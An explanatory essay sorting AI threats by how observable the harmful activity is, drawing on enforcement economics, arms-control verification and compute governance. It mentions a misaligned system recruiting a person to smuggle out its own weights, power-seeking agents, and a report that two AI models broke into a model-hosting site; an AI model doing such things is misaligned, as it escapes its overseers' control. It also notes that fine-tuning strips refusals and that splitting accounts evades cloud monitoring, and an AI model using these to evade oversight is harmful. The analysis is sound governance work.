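# Sorting AI threats by how observable the harmful activity is

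## What it means for an AI threat to be observable

AI threats differ in how much of the harmful activity other people can see. Some harmful uses pass through places such as a company's servers or a large data centre, where somebody can watch and step in. Others happen on a private machine, or inside conversations so ordinary that nobody has a reason to look at them. Sorting threats by observability starts from who could notice the harmful activity, whereas most writers on AI risk sort threats by who intends the harm or by the kind of damage.

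Suppose two people both want step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern.

The first person types the request into a company's chatbot. The model runs on the company's machines, so every word passes through them. The company can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, and enforce its rules of use (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). It can also filter the questions and answers. Filters miss things and people lie about who they are, but the company at least has a chance to refuse the request.

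The second person has downloaded a model and runs it at home. If it came with the same filters, the user switches them off. The user can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples until it stops refusing. The developer does not find out about any of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after such a release, developers cannot monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse, or trace an act or a harm to the person or system responsible (attribution).

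If both people get a usable answer and act on it, the outbreak is the same, and the cases differ only in who could have interrupted it. This assumes that the model at home is good enough. The largest downloadable models take substantial computing power and skill to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mostly from well-resourced actors. The gap in ability is small, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best downloadable models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

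### From chips to harm

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what resources. LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, defines the term more loosely in its entry *Threat Models (AI)* as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Both definitions involve a sequence of steps, each of which happens somewhere.

For most AI threats, the sequence begins with chips. A developer gathers specialised processors in a data centre and uses them for a training run, the computation that produces a model. The size of a run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic done. The run produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model.

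How the model is used next depends on who holds the weights. In hosted use, the provider keeps them and people reach the model over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). In internal use, the organisation that built the model uses it itself, often before releasing it or without releasing it at all. If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight model and allows local use, in which people run it on hardware they control with no provider in between. After using the AI, the user carries out any remaining steps in the world, and then the harm occurs.

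A chokepoint is a step that a harmful project must pass through and that few parties control. Some chokepoints come before anyone uses the model. Downstream chokepoints come afterwards, and the standard example is an order for synthetic DNA.

| Link | What there is to see | Who is placed to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Physical goods that somebody makes, sells and ships | Manufacturers and exporting governments |
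| Training run | Data centres, power use, long jobs on many linked chips | The developer; a cloud company that rents out the chips; governments, including foreign ones, in part |
| Weights | A file | The developer, until it publishes or loses the file |
| Use | Requests, answers, and actions the model takes | The provider (hosted use); the developer (internal use); only the user (local use) |
| Preparation in the world | Purchases, laboratory work, probing of a target | Suppliers, police, intelligence services |
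| Harm | An outbreak, an outage, or a slow change in many people | The public, if the harm has a visible shape |

Visibility drops most when a physical project produces model weights, which are a file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls have worked reasonably well for older dual-use hardware that was material and traceable, but that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges".

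Before that point, several parties have some evidence. A cloud company can suspect a large training run without reading the customer's code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a customer whose rented chips are on a high-bandwidth network is more likely than others to be planning large-scale training, and that the company can tell from the hours of use whether a run above a given size was possible. The company already has this information because it needs it for billing.

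Foreign governments have less direct access. They could combine suppliers' records, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that these methods would struggle to detect data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and training spread over many small clusters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises another difficulty for any scheme to monitor AI chips, which may be kept among other chips or in sensitive military facilities.

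Whether an activity is observable depends on who is observing it. Internal use is the clearest example. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. That organisation can log everything the system does, but regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do. Internal systems generate none of the user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a released product does.

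### Noticing, recognising, and being in time

An activity is observable to a given observer if they can notice it, tell it from harmless activity, and do both in time to act. It helps to consider these conditions separately, because an activity can fail any one of them and meet the other two.

When the person at home asks the downloaded model for help with growing a virus, the request goes unnoticed because nobody else reads it. Anyone who did read it would understand it, and would have time to act because the laboratory work would still lie ahead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls misuse of this kind "unmonitorable" and counts managing open-weight risks as a mutual interest because the models spread across borders.

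A data centre can be visible to satellites but hard to recognise as an AI data centre. Ordinary images can show its construction, and large buildings take long enough to finish that there is time to spot them. Infrared images can suggest that it is running, because chips that work and need cooling around the clock keep it within a narrow temperature range. But the images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other data centre, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and may not always distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings.

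Being closer to an activity does not necessarily let an observer tell whether it is harmful. Cloud companies already collect much high-level data on customers and their jobs, yet *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) leaves open whether anyone can use that data to tell that a job involves, say, malicious hacking. A customer with something to hide can add noise to the pattern of use or split the work across accounts and companies. An observer can act on weaker suspicion, but this raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged.

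Failures of timing are clearest when everyone can see the harmful activity. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading over three million times a month from a single hosting site. Even if evaluators had found and understood a dangerous fault in that model, the copies people had already downloaded would have remained.

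In other cases, time is short because the attacker moves quickly. A report of October 29, 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes how the model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases. The fixes and their purpose were already public, but users had not yet received the update that contained them.

### The five classes

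Developers can grant access to a model in many degrees. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish seven, from models that outsiders cannot touch at all to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use; *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar spectrum that begins with a company's internal use. For observability most of these degrees collapse into one another, because what counts is whose machine stands between the user and the model. Five classes are enough:

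- Large training runs. Outsiders have chips, buildings, electricity and invoices to look at.
- Hosted use. The provider handles the traffic, whether it comes through an app, an API, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the provider's model.
- Internal use. The developer can see it; everyone else depends on what the developer discloses.
- Local use. Only the user is there.
- Harm spread over ordinary use. No single conversation is the harmful one. Somebody who brings every decision to a chatbot, or who slowly loses a skill by handing it over, does nothing that a monitor would flag, and any damage shows up only across months or across many people.

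Harm spread over ordinary use doesn't fit neatly in this list, because the other classes are defined by where the activity takes place and this one by the form of the harm. It can build up through activity on a provider's servers, where every word is recorded. It has its own class because the activity is hard to recognise as harmful even when it is easy to notice. Bengio and colleagues place much of it under "systemic risks", which come from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures and not directly from what an AI system can do.

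Some cases fall between hosted and local use, such as running an open-weight model on a rented cloud machine. The cloud company doesn't provide the model, but it knows who its customer is and how large the bill is. The user is therefore identifiable, much as in hosted use, but their prompts are usually almost as hard to observe as in local use.

A single threat can also move through several classes. In the virus example, a company trains a model in a large run that its cloud supplier could hardly miss, uses it internally for some months, and then publishes the weights. A well-funded group downloads them, fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, works with it locally, and finally has to buy materials. The weights could also be stolen rather than published. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen weights would pose risks much like those of an open release, although they knew of no confirmed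 and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Because the set of possible observers changes from step to step, it makes more sense to classify the steps of a threat model than to give the whole threat one label.

### Sorting by intent

The more familiar way to sort AI threats is by who, if anyone, wanted the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes four areas. In misuse, a user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In mistakes, the system causes harm without knowing it will. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no one party could have prevented the outcome by acting differently.

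The grouping has a practical purpose, which is to put together threats that call for similar countermeasures. Its authors say outright that the areas overlap and leave gaps. One of their own examples is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. (By observability, that case might begin as internal use and end as local use.)

Other schemes are similar. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI might go badly wrong, lists catastrophic misuse, misalignment with loss of control, and concentration of power. Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification, summarised in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), sorts harms by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment.

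In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, he argued, misusing one will mean telling it to act on its own, so a misused system and a misaligned one will look much alike. He also saw similarities in the technical work against them. Monitoring what users ask and monitoring what the AI does need much of the same infrastructure, and finding a model that will one day switch to different goals resembles finding one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger.

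His second argument is that threats in the same category can call for different policies. Terrorists and states might both misuse AI to build biological weapons, but the two cases could call for opposite measures, since open models might help defenders against a state that will have powerful AI anyway. Misaligned systems vary just as much. One might run on "a server in the Bahamas", another might serve a million people from a company's machines, and a third might operate throughout a major military. Ngo proposed replacing misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. He thought a coalition's scale mattered more than whether humans or AIs led it.

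This seems right for detection, because a monitor that reads an agent's actions can stop an attack even if nobody knows whether the idea came from a person or from the model. The argument is weaker for prevention, which often happens at the first step, the one Ngo suggests may not deserve the main attention. A developer can try to train bad aims out of a model, and Shah and colleagues make that their first line of defence against misalignment. Developers can't do that to a hostile stranger, so they have to guard the weights, vet users and restrict access instead.

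Sorting threats by intent also helps little when nobody means any harm. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, thought a likely route to bad outcomes was AI that gives people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they do not care about, and found the usual categories less helpful there. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* similarly argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Shah and colleagues' category of structural risks covers some of these cases, but they leave it out of scope, partly because a developer is poorly placed to deal with such risks.

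Sorting threats by intent helps a developer decide whether to retrain the model, test it more thoroughly, or block a user. Sorting them by observability helps a developer or a government work out whether anyone is in a position to act, and at which link. The two people who wanted help with a virus are both clear cases of misuse, for which Shah and colleagues' recommendations include monitoring and limits on access. Those measures can work on the person using the chatbot, but not on the person at home, whose conversations the developer can't monitor and whose access it can't withdraw.

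## Why what can be seen decides what can be done

A government can try to stop someone at home from releasing a virus by stepping in before they do anything dangerous, after they have done it, or after people fall ill. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) asked which of these times suits which kind of behaviour. His examples are guns, hotels and reservoirs, but his answer depends largely on who knows what, so it applies to AI too.

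### When the law can step in

Prevention stops a dangerous act before it happens, as when a regulator refuses to let a nuclear plant operate or a police officer takes a gun out of someone's hand. Act-based sanctions punish a dangerous act whether or not harm follows. For example, a city may fine a hotel for having no sprinklers even though it has never had a fire. Harm-based sanctions would punish the hotel only after a fire caused harm. Most accident law works this way, because victims can sue only once they have lost something.

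Shavell argues that the choice between stepping in early and waiting for harm depends partly on information. If the state knows less than the person acting about how dangerous an act is, it does better to wait, because harm is evidence of danger. For example, a state that cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on a live wire will struggle to set a fine for leaving one exposed, but it can make the owner pay for an injury. If the state knows more, for instance that an insecticide causes cancer, it should step in early or tell people about the danger.

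The choice also depends on whether a penalty would deter anyone, which depends on the chance of catching the offender and how much the offender has to lose. Cost matters too. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent a lot of bad driving, but it would be far too expensive, so countries fine bad drivers instead.

Shavell's reservoir example combines these considerations. People who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, and posting police around the shore is expensive. A fence is cheap, and it works without anyone identifying the polluters because they all have to pass through the same chokepoint, the shore, to reach the water.

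A fence also keeps out people who only wanted to swim. Shavell makes a similar point about guns: if the state cannot tell which gun carriers will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish those who brandish their weapons than to ban carrying. Prevention therefore stops more harmless activity when the state is less able to tell who is dangerous.

For AI these considerations conflict. Developers usually know more about their models than governments do, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes regulators who cannot verify developers' safety claims. On information alone, that favours waiting for harm. The possible size of the harm favours stepping in early. Fire safety involves the same conflict, and Shavell thinks regulators handle it by sticking to what they can judge with confidence and check cheaply. They require sprinklers, but they don't regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in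 its basement. Liability covers much of the rest, because an owner with assets has a reason to clear away oily rags that no inspector will ever see. (He calls much of this matching of theory to existing law "frankly conjectural".)

### How large a penalty has to be

In Shavell's example, an act brings the person who does it a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so society is better off without the act.

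Suppose an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and causes harm one time in ten. If the law fines only people who cause harm, a fine of 500 has an expected cost of 50, just enough to cancel the benefit. Someone with less than 500 will still go ahead, because a court cannot collect more than they own. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. If the law instead fines the act itself and always catches it, the fine can equal the expected harm of 100, and it will deter anyone with assets of at least 50.

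The assumption that the law always catches the act matters a great deal for AI, because the act may happen on a private machine. The following extension is not Shavell's. Let q be the probability that someone detects the act and the law punishes it. The expected fine is q times the fine, so it cancels the benefit of 50 only if the fine is at least 50/q. The fine must be 100 if q is 50%, 250 if q is 20%, and 500 if q is 10%. The harm-based fine also had to be 500, so at 10% punishing the act no longer has an advantage. Below 10%, punishing the act works only if the offender can pay more than the harm-based fine. At 2%, for example, the fine must be 2,500.

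Dividing by the probability of detection is standard. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, set the best fine at the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. They trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. It makes offenders bear the full harm they cause, whereas 50/q is the smallest penalty that will deter this particular offender.

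The comparison so far favors harm-based fines because it assumes that courts always find whoever caused the harm. If courts find that person in only a share r of cases, the harm-based fine must rise to 500/r, and punishing the act keeps its advantage as long as q is greater than r/10. For someone at home with a downloaded model, q is close to zero until they buy something or approach somebody, and r may be low too. q can be much higher when the model runs on a company's servers.

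Flagging more people raises q, but it can also get innocent people punished. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this weakens deterrence, because it shrinks the difference between what offenders can expect and what everyone else can expect.

### Harms nobody can pay for

Now keep the 10% chance but raise the harm to a billion. The expected harm is 100 million, so society loses whenever the act is worth less than that to the person who does it. Suppose that person has assets of 100,000. A fine can't take more than that, however large the harm. A harm-based fine therefore has an expected cost of at most 10,000, and an act-based fine that is always imposed has an expected cost of at most 100,000. Neither deters someone who values the act at 200,000, whether for money, revenge or a cause.

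Prison makes the threat stronger, but sentences also have a maximum. Polinsky and Shavell note that later years in prison may deter less than the first ones, particularly because criminals are thought to discount the future heavily.

A company has more to lose than an individual, but the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed its assets too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance as a partial remedy for frontier AI, the most capable models. An insurer that prices risk properly charges a dangerous company more, so the company pays for expected losses through its premiums before any harm occurs. The government has to require the policy because a company has no reason to insure against a debt it could never be made to pay. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental liability that judgment-proof firms, those unable to pay for the harm they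 cause, do behave differently, and evidence that compulsory cover can help. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and they need to see what a customer is doing to set the price, which rules out individuals at home.

Act-based penalties have some value even against the largest harms. A company that wants to stay in business has a lot to lose from a heavy fine or a withdrawn licence, so if its dangerous acts are visible, the threat of a penalty can deter it long before anyone is hurt. But deterrence never works on everyone. Society can accept that with car accidents because drivers or their insurers compensate most victims, but nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

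Shavell explains the regulation of nuclear plants in much the same way. An accident could cost far more than the owner has, and years later nobody may be able to tell which cancers it caused. *Catastrophic Liability* likewise concludes that liability cannot prevent every harm from frontier AI, because it comes after the event, and that regulation is also needed. For harms on this scale, society has to rely mainly on prevention, which requires an identifiable point at which to block the harmful activity.

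### What inspection gives away

Usually, no court can collect a fine from a state. States can agree to limit a weapon, but each then needs a way to check that the others comply. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied why states have managed this for some technologies and not others. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so they looked at two ways those uses can be entangled.

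Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical features, such as a battleship's guns and armour, and on whether the military and civilian versions share a development path. It also depends on where each version is deployed and how fast civilian equipment could be converted to military use. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more monitoring.

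Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much sensitive information an inspection reveals. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones, commercial designs worth stealing, and details of anything else on the site.

Vaynman and Volpe identified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. They fall into four groups.

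| Type of technology | Episodes | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology itself | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Three agreements, two with intrusive inspection; none in the other three | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Agreements, mostly checked by each side's own intelligence or by restricted inspection | Warships |
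| Hard to distinguish, many uses (the "dead zone") | 5 | No agreements, except a biological weapons treaty without verification | Cyber weapons |

Nuclear technology shows how states can cope with low distinguishability. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and satellite pictures of the building can't show which it is doing. States therefore let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Vaynman and Volpe think was tolerable because a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors in a shipyard could have learned a great deal more, since navies and merchants both depended on ships. But the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors because each side could recognise a battleship from outside.

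In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspection to verify an agreement but can't accept what it would reveal. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so verifying a ban would have required close inspection. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the necessary inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

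Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. Military systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. States will refuse, because many other military and commercial products will depend on the same technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same framework and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

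*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI arms control with missile treaties. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell missile types apart by measuring their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and research into models' inner workings has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

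I would not treat the forecast for AI as settled.

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory and none as evidence against it, but they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. They also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart, yet they place only biotechnology in the dead zone. The chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections, while the biological weapons treaty has none. Chemical companies had pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, so a large civilian industry does not always prevent intrusive inspections.

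Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI extends their theory to a kind of case they did not test. They describe AI as an enabling technology, but they left technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, out of their data, partly because states gain little from limiting them. The forecast also treats AI as a single thing, although a data centre is much easier to find than a copied file.

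As an alternative, they suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities, by watching for the effects of hostile actions and responding to them. They accept that the response would come only after the damage. This approach is close to a harm-based sanction between states and, like such a sanction, it suits only harms that the victim can absorb.

The conflict between detection and disclosure also arises inside a country. A company that reads all its users' conversations to find a few dangerous ones also learns about everyone else's illnesses, debts and marriages. Such monitoring reveals more as people use chatbots for more things.

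### Warning time and response time

Detection helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. If a harmful project takes 30 days and an observer recognises it on day 20, a five-day response will work, but a two-week response will come too late.

Nuclear inspectors have had to quantify this condition. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's guidance is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state needs to turn diverted material into bomb parts. The guidance assumes that the state has already built the plants, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear components. These assumptions are cautious, but the standard can still leave no time to respond, because it allows inspectors to take about as long to notice the missing material as the state takes to convert it.

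The time available to stop an AI threat varies a lot. Making a virus still requires laboratory work after a chatbot has answered, whereas a cyberattack may need no further physical steps. Ben_N (2026) makes this distinction in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement). If a dangerous process takes weeks and has visible inputs, such as DNA orders or specialised equipment, society has a chance to intervene. If a small group can do it quickly with ordinary resources, the remaining options are much worse.

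The post quotes a friend who compares three threats. If mirror bacteria (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) are very hard to make and the inputs are easy to watch, watching the inputs could be enough. If anyone can someday build a chip factory and train a malevolent superintelligence unnoticed, preventing it may take mass surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about such technologies leads to the same conclusion. If someone could destroy the world by snapping their fingers, no amount of surveillance would help, because nobody could respond in time.

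Ben_N thinks the worst of these cases are very unlikely in the near term, since the most worrying biological attacks still seem to depend on physical steps. The post presents this as a personal judgement. Whether or not it is right, an input that others can see is useful only if the steps after it are slow.

Deciding on a response in advance can also make it quicker. A provider's filter can block an answer as soon as it detects the request, without waiting for a meeting or a warrant. The developer of an open-weight model has its last chance to respond before publication, so Ben_N argues that developers should test models more strictly before releasing weights than before offering access through an API.

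### Offenders who do not calculate

Shavell's arithmetic applies to a person who compares a benefit with an expected penalty. Some of the people who do the most harm don't make this comparison, or don't expect to live to face the penalty. An 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, could not be fined or imprisoned because she then killed herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

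This objection is serious for deterrence and much less so for prevention. A fence stops even people who haven't thought about the penalty. Arresting someone for a dangerous act can also prevent the next one, even if the arrest frightens nobody, and Shavell counts imprisonment for this purpose as prevention. But the police can make that arrest only if somebody notices the earlier act, so observability matters more when offenders don't calculate. Companies and governments do weigh consequences, and for them the original arithmetic is a fair approximation.

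### Observers who do not act

The Tumbler Ridge case raises a harder objection, because OpenAI had noticed the attacker's ChatGPT account before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company's automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy, but it saw no credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police. The shooting came eight months later. OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account only after her name became public.

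O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may pose a risk without discussing a target, means and timing. O'Leary added that the company would now refer the account to the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegation.

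Nobody can know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack. Still, hosted use partly worked as intended. A monitor flagged the account, people reviewed it, and they had months to respond. The provider responded by withdrawing the tool, but this did little about the person, and the second account meant that the withdrawal was incomplete.

Arms control had an early version of this problem. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it also fears the consequences. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé reasoned that if the injured country merely restores the military balance that existed before the treaty, a cheat is no worse off than before if caught and gains if undetected. Punishment would have to go further, and the country imposing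 it would have to accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

Forty years later, Roberts found new reasons for not acting on violations, even though there were many more institutions for dealing with them. A violation in one region may not threaten most other members of the treaty. Allies had also come to doubt American evidence, sometimes with good reason and sometimes because doubting it was more convenient than acting on it.

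In the worked example, if a monitor detects half of all dangerous acts and its owner acts on a fifth of those, q is 10% and the act-based penalty has lost its advantage. Better detection alone could raise q to 20% at most, while acting on every detection would raise it to 50%.

### Technologies that change category

A classification by observability can also go out of date. Five of Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies moved between groups. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight, and it rejected the inspections needed to tell them apart. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles were kept in hardened silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. According to Vaynman and Volpe,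 missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart mainly because of how the Soviets built and deployed them, and only slightly because of better American satellites.

Satellites, drones and biotechnology moved the other way, into the dead zone, as their uses multiplied or their military and civilian versions converged. AI can become less visible in a single day, when a developer publishes a model's weights. Even if that developer doesn't, a rival may publish a model of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates that published models catch up after four months on average. At that rate, a dangerous ability that exists only on monitored servers today could be running on private machines in about four months.

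## Large training runs

Anyone can copy a published model's weights, but training the most capable models takes a construction project that few organisations can afford. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and gives three reasons governments try to regulate computing power, or compute: training needs physical infrastructure that other people can detect, sellers can refuse chips to particular buyers, and a count of floating-point operations (FLOP) gives a rough idea of what a model may be able to do.

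Large training runs use so much electricity that they are hard to overlook. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a six-hundredth of what the largest runs now draw.

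The chips for large training runs come from a small number of companies. According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML and a few others make the machines that TSMC needs. Most of these companies are in the United States or allied countries. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a rule about them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and they often use more than 100,000 of these chips at once.

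A large training run can be short. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second. If 100,000 of them work at 40% of that speed, a typical assumption, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. The data center that houses them takes far longer to build. Outsiders therefore get plenty of warning that somebody could train a large model, but very little warning that a run has started.

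### Threats that need a large run

This stage matters mainly for the threat of loss of control, which O'Gara and colleagues say could happen in two ways. People might hand decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing the same, or a developer might accidentally build agents that seek power. Both are most worrying for the most capable systems, which for now come from large training runs.

Races between states also depend on large training runs. If each government suspects that the others are secretly training something more powerful, each has a reason to hurry and skip safety work, even if all would prefer to go slower. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable evidence of how others use their chips would weaken that pressure. For this to help, a government only needs to know that no rival has a run above an agreed size under way.

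Most misuse needs only a model that already exists, so someone at home who wants help with a virus doesn't have to carry out a large training run. Monitoring training runs can warn a government that a model with dangerous abilities may be coming, but it cannot stop people from misusing existing models.

### The legal thresholds

Lawmakers have used the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. The table lists the three thresholds that have mattered most.

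| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk; safety evaluations, adversarial testing, risk mitigation and reports of serious incidents | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency duties, incident reports and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk; penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted September 2025 |
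| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A report to the federal government on the run, cybersecurity and risk management | In effect from October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* still listed SB 53 as current law in May 2026. The American order is no longer in force, but Ansari thinks it showed that a government can run a reporting scheme of this kind. Nobody learned how accurate the reports would have been if a developer had wanted to mislead.

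The European duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order companies to fix problems, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of the most advanced models must also address loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

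The evaluation unit had only 36 people to use these strong powers when they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office now also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

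All three laws rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to verify those figures or confirm that developers have disclosed every run. The detection methods below are attempts to provide one.

### Finding the buildings and the chips

Satellite images and electricity data are the easiest evidence to get, because they need no cooperation from the operator. Rahman considers it impossible to hide a frontier-scale data centre from them, given its size and power use. But satellite images and total electricity use are poor evidence of what a building is for. Ansari notes that the electricity total can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial modelling.

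A second approach is to track the chips. In a registry, owners report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip, so that a government can work out who has enough for a large run. Owners can lie, so several proposals combine the registry with a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that can be solved only with that chip's secret key, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

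Chips that stopped responding would be a warning, at least if many stopped at once. But Rahman points out that most chips already in use lack the necessary firmware, and that this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

Cloud companies' billing records are another source of evidence. Ansari rates them as usable now, and identity checks on customers as close to ready. Neither covers a developer that owns its data centres, and no single cloud company sees what its customers rent elsewhere.

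### Reading the chips

Telemetry, the readings a chip produces about its own operation, can help show what the chip is doing, which its location doesn't reveal. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether a monitor could recognise training from nine such readings, taken once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of the nine exposes the model, its data or the user's code.

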